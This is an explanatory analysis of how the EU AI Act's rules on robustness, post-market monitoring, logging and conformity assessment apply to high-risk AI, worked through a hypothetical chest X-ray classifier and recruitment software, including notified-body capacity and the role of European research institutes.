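The backup also needs enough capacity for days when the software withholds many more scores than usual. If the hospital installs an unlisted scanner that takes 30% of its 200 daily X-rays, the detector from the earlier example will withhold about 64 scores a day, up from about 12. If the hospital has cut radiologists' hours because it relies on the software, it won't have enough staff to carry out the fail-safe plan.

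Switching off machines that move may itself be dangerous, so *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for monitoring autonomous robots under the AI Act, includes a protocol for safe transitions.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, disregard an output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A radiologist may start to ignore all alarms if five out of six turn out to be false.

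Some developers show heatmaps of the image areas that influenced a result, hoping doctors will notice when the software relied on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues found little evidence that this works. Adding a measure of how much the heatmap concentrated on the chest never raised the AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For one classifier in Hanoi, it made detection worse, because the relation between plausible heatmaps and correct answers had reversed. A provider should not rely on heatmaps alone to meet Article 14.

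### Logs and feedback loops

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, went to public enquiry in May 2026. It lists post-market monitoring and monitoring by the deployer among the purposes of logs. Under its definition of traceability, an authority should be able to use the logs to verify that the system was working "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". For the X-ray classifier, the logs would need to record at least the scanner model, the view, the software version, the detector's score and any decision to withhold a result.

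The draft also mentions changes in prediction accuracy as possible events to log, but software can log these only after someone supplies the correct diagnoses. The AI Act sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs, but a missed tumour may not be found until years later. Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

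Diagnoses can also be misleading if the system has influenced them. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia and the classifier finds 80. The radiologists, partly relying on it, find only 10 of the other 20. The hospital's records then contain 90 cases, so the classifier appears to have found 89% of cases (80 of 90) instead of 80%. If it learns from these records, the ten missed cases enter its training data as healthy patients, which makes it more likely to miss similar cases.

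This is the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 requires providers of continuously learning systems to reduce. The company could have radiologists read a random sample of images before seeing the score, and use only those readings for training and evaluation. It could also test each new version on a fixed set of independently diagnosed images before release. A classifier that has stopped learning cannot reinforce its own errors this way, but its provider would still overestimate its sensitivity.

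### A monitoring plan step by step

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider needs a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Systems that do not learn after release need a plan too, because their performance can drift when inputs or surroundings change (*Navigating the EU AI Act*, 2025).

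The Commission originally had until February 2026 to provide a template for the monitoring plan. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) observes that little is known about the plan beyond its scope and some general recommendations. The amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page gives a new deadline of 2 September 2027 for guidance that includes a template. That is three months before the rules start to apply to recruitment software and eleven months before they start to apply to medical devices. Medical device makers may add the required elements to the monitoring plans they already have under medical device law.

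In the meantime, AESIA has published a guide to monitoring plans that lists indicators for the AI system, its infrastructure, users' actions and security. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests that providers describe how they will use the plan to detect drift, how results will trigger corrective action and how deployers' feedback will enter the evaluation. For the X-ray company, a plan could have five steps.

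The company could use the detector's weekly number of alarms as its drift statistic. This count can reveal a change across many images even if the detector is unreliable for single ones. If a hospital takes 1,400 X-rays a week, all of them familiar, a false alarm rate of 5% produces about 70 alarms. Chance alone would produce 95 or more in only about one week in 500. If a new scanner took 10% of the images and the detector caught 95% of those, the expected number would rise to 196. A detector that caught only 49% of them would still average about 132 alarms.

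A scanner that took 1% of the images would raise the count only to about 83, an increase that would usually go unnoticed. Tracking more statistics helps but adds false warnings. At the same error rate, tracking ten statistics at 50 hospitals would produce about one false warning a week. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends also monitoring incident reports, software updates and how often clinicians override the system. Sudden changes in any of these can matter even when the images look normal.

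Checking whether sensitivity has fallen requires patients' diagnoses, because statistics based only on images cannot show it. Hospitals usually investigate positive results more thoroughly than negative ones, so missed cases are the least likely to receive a correct label. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have pneumonia, and the classifier misses 15 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients. Radiologists who rechecked a random 500 of the 8,925 negative results would find fewer than one missed case on average.

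The company can find missed findings more efficiently by rechecking more of the images that scored just below the cut-off. Chapagai and colleagues found that missed findings tended to score close to the cut-off, and that the distance from it predicted misses with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.84. To estimate sensitivity fairly, the company must still recheck some low-scoring images and give them more weight in the calculation.

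*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring riskier systems more often and keeping the delay before detection as short as possible. The number of cases limits how often a company can re-measure sensitivity. In the earlier test calculation, the company needed at least 228 pneumonia patients to show that a measured sensitivity of 88% cleared a threshold of 84%. A hospital with 200 X-rays a day and a pneumonia rate of 1% takes 114 days to see that many. Pooling data from several hospitals is faster but can hide a hospital where the classifier fails. The plan should therefore include extra checks after events such as a scanner replacement.

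A monitoring plan should define which results trigger action. Suppose the company has 100 confirmed cases and requires a sensitivity of 84%. With the same 95% confidence bounds as before, detecting at least 91 cases shows that the classifier meets the requirement, and detecting 77 or fewer shows that it does not. Anything in between is inconclusive. If the company acts only on proof of failure, it will miss a classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% about three times in four. If it acts whenever it lacks proof of success, it will act more than three times in four on a classifier with a true sensitivity of 88%, which meets the requirement. A sensible plan would require a closer investigation in the middle range and suspension after a proven failure.

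The right corrective action depends on the cause of the errors. If the classifier still ranks patients well but misses cases, as with oedema at Stanford, a new cut-off may be enough. If one scanner causes the errors, the company can withhold scores for that scanner's images until it has retested the classifier on them. Retraining takes longer and may require a new conformity assessment. *Logging and incident management*, from the Norwegian health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), gives hospitals the options of asking the supplier for an update, changing their own procedures, or phasing out the system.

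If the company has reason to think that the classifier no longer complies with the Act, Article 20 requires the company to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, and the European Commission published a draft form for these reports in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so a fall in sensitivity that nobody has yet linked to patient harm may never appear in an incident report.

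### What an inspector could verify

An inspector could check much of this plan without a single diagnosis, but not whether it protects patients.

| Part of the plan | What records can show | What requires correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Its results on stored test images and the number of scores it withheld | Whether the withheld scores would have been wrong |
| Drift statistic | The weekly values and the limit | Whether the change reduced sensitivity |
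| Re-measurement | Dates, sample sizes and how the company chose the images | The classifier's current sensitivity |
| Trigger | When the company set it and whether it acted each time | How many failing systems it misses |
| Corrective action | The delay and which hospitals the company informed | Whether performance recovered |

A provider could keep complete records for the middle column and have almost nothing for the last one. An inspector should therefore also ask what share of results the provider later compared with a reliable diagnosis, separately for positive and negative results. If the provider has checked 90% of the positive results but only 2% of the negative ones, its sensitivity figure depends heavily on how it chose that 2%. For recruitment software, the provider may have checked none of the rejected applicants.

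## Conformity assessment and who checks the evidence

Conformity assessment is the examination of a provider's evidence before a system goes on sale. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries it out. Providers do it themselves for recruitment software and most other listed uses. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, assesses the X-ray classifier and some biometric systems.

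### The routes in Article 43

| System | Procedure | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, exams and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
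| The X-ray classifier | The medical device procedure plus parts of Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products whose own safety law allows self-assessment, such as some toys | The procedure in that law | The manufacturer, if standards cover every high-risk requirement |

Under internal control, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and confirms that development and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to authorities on request, but does not have to send it to anyone before the sale.

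Under Annex VII, a notified body can obtain full access to the training and test data where it needs them, and can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed.

In July 2026 the European Union replaced only paragraph 3 of Article 43, which covers regulated products. The new text requires the notified body to assess both the classifier and the X-ray company's quality management system under the AI Act. The Annex VII rules on periodic audits also apply. If a product also falls under Annex III, its provider follows the product procedure.

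A separate amendment makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing certain biometric systems, mainly those made by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on. The Office must assign the assessments to notified bodies, and the provider pays for them.

### If no robustness standard exists in time

If the Commission has cited no robustness standard by 2 December 2027, when the rules begin to apply to Annex III uses, a provider of recruitment software would still assess its own system. It would do so without a common benchmark for robustness or an outside check. It would also lack a presumption of conformity for robustness, and Annex IV would require it to describe in detail the solutions it had used instead.

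If no harmonised standard covers robustness, a biometric system may need assessment by a notified body. Article 43 requires the Annex VII procedure, which involves a notified body, where harmonised standards do not exist and no common specifications are available. It does not expressly cover the case where standards exist for most requirements but not for robustness. A careful provider would still go to a notified body, because otherwise it would be judging its own robustness claim without a standard. The rule is clearer for products such as toys, whose manufacturers can use the self-assessment option only if standards or common specifications cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

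The X-ray company needs a notified body either way, but without a standard two such bodies might judge the same evidence differently.

Some systems will be exempt from the assessment for years. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the company sells the first unit of its classifier in July 2028, it could sell the same version to a hospital with very different patients in 2031 without an assessment under the AI Act. However, systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

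### The shortage of notified bodies

A notified body needs a designation that matches the system it assesses, and the 2026 amendment introduced codes for these designations. The codes for the X-ray classifier are AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. Recruitment software has no code because no notified body assesses it.

Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, expected designation to begin perhaps in early 2027, after the EU and national governments adopted the necessary rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices before August 2028. Team-NB has an interest here because its members would have to go through the new procedure, but the EU also acknowledges delays in setting up the national assessment framework. The Commission's plans, available on IPEX, a document exchange for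 EU parliaments, include guidelines on the competences these bodies need and how to designate them.

The amendment allows bodies already notified under product law to assess AI in those products if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes this as a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end about six months before the high-risk rules apply to medical devices, but the article itself sets only the application deadline. If a body had applied but was still waiting for designation in August 2028, it could therefore be unclear whether its assessments were valid.

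The testing company DEKRA announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for biometrics. Biometric Update's article *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* called it the first officially authorised organisation for such assessments. That claim goes too far if it rests on the accreditation alone, because accreditation is evidence of competence, and a member state must still designate the company and notify the Commission. Providers can look up designated bodies in NANDO, the Commission's public database.

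### The robustness part of the file

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. It has no separate section on robustness, so the provider has to present the evidence for it across several entries.

| Part of the case | The X-ray company's entry | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | Scanner models, views, patients and excluded uses | Intended purpose (Annex IV) |
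| Test data | Four hospitals, with dates, selection rules and the source of each diagnosis | Main characteristics of the test data (Annex IV) |
| Metrics | Sensitivity at the cut-off that hospitals will use | Metrics for accuracy and robustness, and why they are appropriate (Annex IV) |
| Threshold | A lower confidence bound of at least 84%, with reasons and the date of the decision | Thresholds defined before testing (Article 9) |
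| Results by subgroup | Sensitivity by hospital, scanner, view, age and sex | Accuracy for specific groups of people (Annex IV) |
| Known failures | Missed oedema on front-to-back images | Limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes (Annex IV) |
| Monitoring plan | Drift statistics, rechecked images and triggers for action | The plan under Article 72 (Annex IV) |

Annex IV's entry on subgroups requires accuracy figures for specific persons or groups of persons, but not for specific sites or equipment. This gap matters for distribution shift because a company could report its results by age and sex, and arguably satisfy the entry, without revealing that its system fails at one hospital, such as hospital D in the earlier example.

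The provider must also include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by those responsible. If it ran the robustness test six times and passed once, the five failures belong in the file too, where an assessor can see them.

Small companies may submit all this in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, but the Commission still has to create the form. If it includes only a summary of the test results, without the individual results, an assessor will not be able to repeat any calculation.

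The quality management standard, EN 18286, governs how a company produces this evidence. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the version that went to public enquiry, requires each provider to turn the legal requirements, including robustness, into system requirements that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. Test plans must state the test conditions and include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. The provider therefore normally needs a numerical criterion, which it chooses itself.

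The draft also distinguishes verification from validation. For the classifier, verification would show that sensitivity reaches 84% on the listed scanners, while validation would show that this figure and the list are adequate for the hospitals that will use the software. A provider can therefore complete verification flawlessly even if the list of scanners is wrong.

Article 15 leaves open how long monitoring must continue. One clause of the CEN-CENELEC draft would require it until a system is no longer in use, so the X-ray company could not stop monitoring an old version when it ended support.

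### What an assessor can recompute

The assessor needs a table with one row for each test image, giving the classifier's score, the recorded diagnosis, the patient's code, the hospital and the scanner. With it, the assessor can recalculate the company's sensitivity, confidence bound and subgroup results in an afternoon. Grouping the rows by hospital would reveal the problem at hospital D even if the company had not reported it.

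An assessor with access to the training data can also check whether it includes any of the test patients. Suppose the classifier detected 352 of 400 pneumonia cases in the company's test, for a lower bound of 85.1%. The assessor compares patient codes and discovers that 30 of the 400 patients had earlier X-rays in the training set, and that the classifier detected all 30. Without them, the result is 322 of 370, or 87.0%. The lower bound falls to 83.9%, and the classifier no longer meets the 84% threshold.

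An assessor that can also run the classifier, even remotely, can confirm that the stored scores came from the version on sale. It can blur the test images again, submit the children's X-rays, and check that the software gives no score.

### What an assessor can only judge for plausibility

The diagnoses are harder to check. An assessor can read how the company obtained them and how often two radiologists agreed, but can't tell from the spreadsheet whether a diagnosis is right. Having another radiologist reread a sample would help, though some cases would remain uncertain without a later scan or laboratory result.

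The assessor also cannot easily tell why the file covers these four hospitals. The company may have chosen them before testing, or tested on eight and kept the four with the best results. Contracts, data transfers and ethics approvals would show how many hospitals supplied images. A dated test plan would be stronger evidence, particularly if the company had deposited it with a third party before testing began.

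The threshold also requires judgement, because recalculating the results cannot show how many missed cases of pneumonia are acceptable. The company might defend 84% by citing published results for radiologists, and an assessor could check the source and ask whether those radiologists read similar images.

### What would need new data

The file cannot show how the classifier will perform at a new hospital, which is that hospital's main concern. It also cannot show how the classifier handles a scanner released last month or whether sensitivity has fallen since the test. To find out, someone has to collect images and reliable diagnoses.

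A small independent sample can still catch serious failures, though it would miss most moderate ones. Suppose a notified body collects 50 pneumonia cases at a fifth hospital and raises an objection if the classifier finds 37 or fewer, which would show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is below 84%. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 70% would fail this check about 78% of the time, but one with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail only about 19% of the time. At a pneumonia rate of 1%, finding 50 cases would still require about 5,000 images.

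### The draft framework for assessors

Conformity assessment is the last of the ten areas in the Commission's standardisation request, and JTC 21 is drafting prEN 18285 to cover it. According to DIN, the project began in October 2024. It specifies procedures for both the internal route and the notified body route, mainly for providers of high-risk systems. StandICT.eu's *AI Conformity assessment framework (prEN 18285)* instead describes the audience as chiefly organisations that develop certification schemes or test and certify AI systems.

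The X-ray company could use a text written for providers to prepare and organise its case. A text written for certifiers could instead make two notified bodies more likely to examine that case in the same way. DIN's description fits the AI Act more closely, because it names Article 43 and both annexes. Neither description mentions a method for deciding whether evidence of robustness is sufficient, so the robustness standard probably still has to provide one.

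An earlier document, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (CEN/CLC/TR 17894, 2024), is already available, but it is a technical report, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. It covers the assessment process and analyses gaps. It also defines what an assessor can assess and reviews how far AI makes it harder to judge software engineering and data quality. An assessor could use it to plan an examination, but not to decide whether a loss of eight percentage points at a new hospital is too much.

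### Sandboxes, trials and outside evaluations

Every EU member state must have access to a working regulatory sandbox, like the Spanish one behind AESIA's robustness guide, by 2 August 2027. That is only four months before the rules apply to recruitment software, and a year before they apply to the X-ray classifier. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take a sandbox's exit report positively into account. The report's value as evidence of robustness will depend on whether the sandbox tested the system on new data or only reviewed the provider's documents.

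The 2026 amendment also extends the AI Act's rules on real-world testing outside sandboxes to regulated products such as medical devices. The X-ray company could run such a test at a new hospital before release, although it would also have to follow medical device law. These tests normally last at most six months, in which time a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day, 1% of them showing pneumonia, would see about 360 cases. That would be enough cases to clear the 84% threshold if the measured sensitivity were 88%, but the result would apply only to that hospital.

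Independent evaluations of products already in use suggest what a review of documents alone can miss. Epic's own tests of its first sepsis model would have looked impressive in such a review, and the model's poor performance became clear only when outside researchers tested it on new data. Epic's tests of the second version were a better guide to how it performed.

Audit checklists are usually less demanding. For example, an auditor could complete the ISACA-based check on data drift from records alone, without measuring the system's performance.

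### When a change needs a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current user. An unplanned change counts as substantial if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A hospital buys an unlisted scanner and the software stays the same | No, because the system has not changed |
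| The company retrains the classifier for a new scanner under its original plan | No, if the change stays within the plan |
| The company retrains it without a plan, and sensitivity at one hospital falls below the threshold | Yes |
| The company retrains it without a plan, and it passes every test again | Unclear |
| The company extends it to children without having planned to | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |

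The first row shows that the concept fits distribution shift poorly. A new scanner may reduce performance far more than retraining does, but it triggers no new assessment. In that case, only monitoring and the duty to correct a non-compliant system protect patients.

When it is unclear whether an update is a substantial change, the company could argue that compliance is unaffected because the new version passes the tests. A notified body could reply that the old test results describe a different model. The company has to repeat the tests before it can make its argument, so it would avoid the formal procedure but not much of the testing. CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard would require validation before release even for changes that are not substantial.

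Under the same draft, a company that wants to rely on a planned change can document its expected effect on performance, a step-by-step procedure with acceptance limits, and the cumulative impact of all planned changes. Documenting the cumulative impact prevents a slow decline. If each update may lose up to 1.5 percentage points of sensitivity compared with the previous version, six updates could lower sensitivity from 88% to 79% without any of them breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one originally assessed would avoid this.

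Article 25 also makes a hospital the new provider, and therefore responsible, if it retrains the classifier on its own images and the change is substantial. Since July 2026, the article has expressly required the original company to supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

The exemption for older systems gives companies a reason not to update them. A company whose classifier was on sale before August 2028 might retrain it to cope with new scanners, but a significant change in design would bring the product under the high-risk rules. Leaving the classifier as it is would be cheaper, even if its performance is declining.

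### Does self-assessment reward paperwork?

The main objection to internal control is that one company chooses the domain, the test data and the threshold, and then decides whether the result is good enough. A recruitment software provider could compile a complete file from tests at a single employer. Nobody outside the provider would have to read that file before the software began ranking applicants at other employers.

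Defenders of self-assessment can cite market surveillance. Authorities can obtain the documentation and datasets, and they can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Where the AI Office is responsible, it can also inspect premises, demand access to the system, appoint outside experts, and recover its costs if it finds a breach. These powers would let an authority carry out all the checks described above.

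Enforcement powers deter careless providers only if authorities use them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies the lower figure is the limit. For a start-up with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum is €150,000. If authorities examined and fined one careless start-up in 50, the expected fine would be at most €3,000, far less than the likely cost of collecting test data from several employers. Losing the right to sell the product would hurt much more, so the threat of withdrawal probably matters more than the fine.

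Liability gives some providers another reason to test properly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured patient shows that a product breached mandatory safety requirements, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence. This helps people harmed by an X-ray classifier but does little for rejected job applicants, because the directive does not compensate for discrimination or purely financial loss. Applicants would have to rely on other laws, and they may never learn that the software made a mistake.

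The practical argument against requiring third-party assessment is strongest in the short term. If every Annex III system needed assessment by a notified body in December 2027, providers would compete for bodies that member states had barely begun to designate. Small firms might wait longest, and notified bodies under pressure might approve files too quickly.

Outside assessment can also fail. The French company PIP sold breast implants made with industrial silicone even though a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had assessed its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to examine devices or make unannounced visits unless they had evidence of a problem. Medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. But the provider still pays the notified body's fees, and a notified body that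 only reads the provider's test report will miss the same problems the provider missed.

Critics of self-assessment are therefore right about the incentive, but having someone else review the file solves only part of the problem. For distribution shift, an independent test on data the provider did not choose would add more than another review of the same file. Authorities could start by testing small samples of the systems that affect the most people, which would cost far less than sending every provider to a notified body.

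Article 43 also lets the Commission extend the notified body route to other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. To judge how well internal control works, the Commission will need authorities to request the files for a reasonable number of self-assessed systems and test those systems, because the files otherwise stay with the providers.

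## The role of research and technology organisations

Before a committee can put a robustness test into a standard, someone has to invent it and try it on real systems. In Europe, research and technology organisations do much of this work. They are publicly supported institutes that do applied research for companies and governments. The best known are Fraunhofer in Germany, CEA in France, TNO in the Netherlands, VTT in Finland and RISE in Sweden. These organisations also send experts to standards committees, help run test sites and sell their services.

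| Organisation | Main work | What it could do for the X-ray company |
|---|---|---|
| University | Basic research and teaching | Publish a new way to detect unfamiliar images |
| Research and technology organisation | Applied research, paid for by public funds, grants and company contracts | Turn the method into a tool and try it on the classifier |
| Metrology institute | Accurate, comparable measurement | Supply reference images with well-established diagnoses |
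| Commercial certifier | Checking products against standards for a fee | Assess the classifier and issue a certificate |

Some organisations do more than one of these jobs. LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, also certifies products, and its subsidiary GMED is a notified body for medical devices.

### Experts for the committees

JTC 21 has had trouble finding people who know how to measure robustness. An undated StandICT.eu notice, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, said the committee was "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects. The EU pays some experts to take part through the StandICT.eu fellowship programme, which has given more than 900 experts over €7 million for work on all kinds of digital standards, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That is roughly €7,800 each, which might cover travel and a few weeks' work, but a standard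 takes years to develop.

Public researchers hold some senior positions. Lauriane Aufrant of Inria, France's national computer science institute, was leading the French delegation to JTC 21 in March 2024. ERCIM News' *ERCIM webinar on AI standardization* reports that Aufrant considered research institutions important for keeping the Act's implementation up to date with the technology.

Published figures on participation do not separate applied research institutes from universities. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) has the fullest count and is the source of the 55% figure for companies and consultancies. It also covers national "mirror committees", which prepare each country's position.

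| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people) | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (89 people) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |

The 16% for JTC 21 is 23 people. Even if all 23 worked for applied research institutes, the 78 people from companies and consultancies would outnumber them by more than three to one. These numbers are uncertain because Corporate Europe Observatory found most of the members through LinkedIn, and the Commission put the full membership at more than 200. The committee's own questionnaire does not show how many members are academics, because its published total combines them with civil society, public authorities and independents.

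*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes the imbalance to resources. Large multinationals can maintain teams of experts, while NGOs, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. Applied research institutes are probably in between, because they can assign a researcher to a committee for the length of a funded project.

A few people can still strongly influence the text. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work in practice and at most five wrote the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. An institute that arrives with a finished test method can do the same.

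Large firms can also influence standards through the national delegations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three of them. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, but they can influence the discussion that leads to it.

### Catalogues of checks

The best-known German contribution is *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute for data analysis and AI. It is meant for both developers who want to make a system trustworthy and assessors who have to examine it. The chapter on reliability, one of six subjects in the catalogue, deals with robustness, uncertainty and changes during operation. Developers using the catalogue analyse the risks, set targets, document their measures and argue that the remaining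 risk is acceptable.

Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* is meant to turn abstract quality standards into criteria for a particular application. The X-ray company could use it to organise its evidence about new scanners and hospitals, and an assessor could see which subjects the company had skipped. But the company would still have to choose the hospitals and the sensitivity threshold itself.

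Other institutes have worked on particular sectors. Fraunhofer HHI's *Evaluation of the Quality of AI Systems* describes prototype test criteria and procedures for AI in medical diagnosis and prognosis, developed in a project with Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. The BSI has also published a catalogue for finance, which contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. Such catalogues are a step towards the domain-specific lists that Tamponi and colleagues want, but a criterion helps with distribution shift only if it specifies which change to test.

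A web page from a third institute, Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides the evidence for Article 15 into items that a checklist can settle and items that require judgement. An assessor can answer yes or no to whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions", and whether an alert system exists for drops in performance. The assessor has to judge whether the tests cover all relevant scenarios and whether the system performs reliably in the real world.

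The second group contains most of what matters for distribution shift. If the X-ray company tested on blurred images from its own training hospitals and installed an alarm, it could answer yes to both questions without testing at any new hospital.

None of these catalogues gives a presumption of conformity. There is no harmonised standard on robustness yet, so it is too early to know which of their checks JTC 21 will adopt.

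### Tools and industrial trials

France concentrated on tools for industry. A press release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), describes a four-year, €45 million programme that began in January 2021 with a core group of 13 French companies and research organisations. The technological research institute IRT SystemX led the programme, and nearly fifty partners eventually took part.

One of its trials involved software for inspecting welds at the carmaker Renault. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* explains that the software had already been shown to be feasible, but quality managers hesitated to use it at stations where an operator was checking the welds, especially critical ones. The partners used the programme's components to evaluate the software's robustness, explicability and monitoring functions, applying the method from end to end for the first time.

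The trial showed that a manufacturer can fit such an evaluation into real industrial work. Another carmaker could reuse the procedure, but to compare results it would need failure rates before and after a stated change, such as a new camera or different lighting. A standard would need the same details to turn the procedure into a test with a pass mark.

IRT SystemX (2025) credits Confiance.ai with a "critical role" in developing European standards for evaluating and certifying AI components. Outsiders cannot check this claim by tracing clauses in the working drafts back to the programme, because ongoing standards projects are confidential (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11*, 2025).

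Fraunhofer IKS, an institute for safe software systems, has published *Robuscope*, an online service that measures the robustness and uncertainty of a model's predictions without needing sensitive data. The institute's *Results of the Robustness Evaluation* gives an example with ten kinds of picture, such as cats, ships and trucks. The average "prediction stability" was 0.85 for correct answers and 0.44 for wrong ones. This is the desired pattern, because unstable predictions can then be used to flag possible mistakes.

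The warning worked better for some kinds of picture than for others. The gap between correct and wrong answers was 0.49 for ships and trucks but 0.23 for cats. A single cut-off would therefore probably catch fewer errors on cats, or raise more false alarms. The X-ray company might find similar differences between pneumonia and oedema.

As with AESIA's local tests, the result applies only to the examples a user supplies. To learn how its system performs at a new hospital, the X-ray company would need images and diagnoses from that hospital.

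The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods uses similar vocabulary, defining stability as the ability "to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Two tools can both report "stability" but use different perturbations and formulas, so the similar vocabulary does not make Robuscope's score a standard measure.

### Testing and Experimentation Facilities

The X-ray company's main practical problem is access to unfamiliar hospitals, which a good tool does not solve. The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) could help. Via Ritzau's *European Testing and Experimentation Facilities (xTEF) are open for business* lists four, for healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. All four started in January 2023, with about €60 million each from the Commission and member states. According to the AI Act's preamble, such facilities should give technical and scientific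 support to providers and notified bodies.

The healthcare facility, TEF-Health, has 51 partners, including hospitals, medical universities, metrology institutes and certification authorities, according to EBRAINS's *TEF-Health*. TEF-Health's *TEF Health Call 2026* (2026) offers small companies discounted access to new validation services. The network's facilities include laboratories, data and real-world test environments.

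Spreading a test across more hospitals can make the same number of patients count for more. In the earlier example, 400 pneumonia cases from four hospitals were worth only 201 independent cases, fewer than the 228 needed to clear the 84% threshold with a measured sensitivity of 88%. TEF-Health's *Belgian Node Brochure* (2026) describes a network across eight member states. If one hospital in each country supplied 50 cases, the effective sample size would be

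400 / (1 + 49 × 0.01) ≈ 268.

The classifier would now pass with the same measured sensitivity and no additional patients. However, hospitals in different countries may differ more than hospitals in one country. If the intraclass correlation were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the 400 cases would be equivalent to only about 202 independent cases, and the classifier would fail again. The company would have to estimate this correlation from the results, which is difficult with only eight hospitals.

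Access alone does not guarantee a demanding test. A company that pays for a service may ask for hospitals where it expects its product to do well, and it has little reason to publish a bad result. A test at a TEF would be stronger evidence if the facility chose the hospitals and gave the full report to the notified body. Publishing anonymised results would also help JTC 21 see how much performance usually drops.

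### Reference data and Article 15(2)

Article 15(2) lists metrology authorities among the organisations the Commission works with to encourage benchmarks. A metrology institute normally compares an instrument with a reference whose value and uncertainty it knows. A laboratory can test a water meter, for example, by passing a known volume of water through it. The equivalent for the X-ray classifier would be a set of images with reliable diagnoses, from known scanners and patients.

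Diagnoses are much harder to establish than volumes of water. Suppose 3% of the patients recorded as having pneumonia do not have it. A perfect classifier would not flag them, so its sensitivity would appear to be 97%. The institute could reduce such errors by using later CT scans or laboratory results, but patients who had these extra tests may be more seriously ill than the rest, which would make the reference set less representative.

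The institute would also have to keep the images secret. If providers could train on them, a good score would no longer be evidence that the software performs well on unfamiliar data. Providers would therefore have to submit their software to the institute or let the institute run it remotely.

With a fixed test set and procedure, two laboratories should obtain the same result for the same classifier. This would resolve many disputes between a provider and an assessor. But if the set contained no images from portable scanners, both laboratories would miss the same failures. Someone would have to update the set as hospitals bought new equipment, and the old and new versions would need some images in common to keep scores comparable.

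### When the project ends

Standards last longer than most research projects. CEN and CENELEC review each standard at least every five years, and someone has to know by then whether its tests still work. ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI* reports that Confiance.ai ended in September 2024, nearly two years before the German standards body opened the separate project on robustness.

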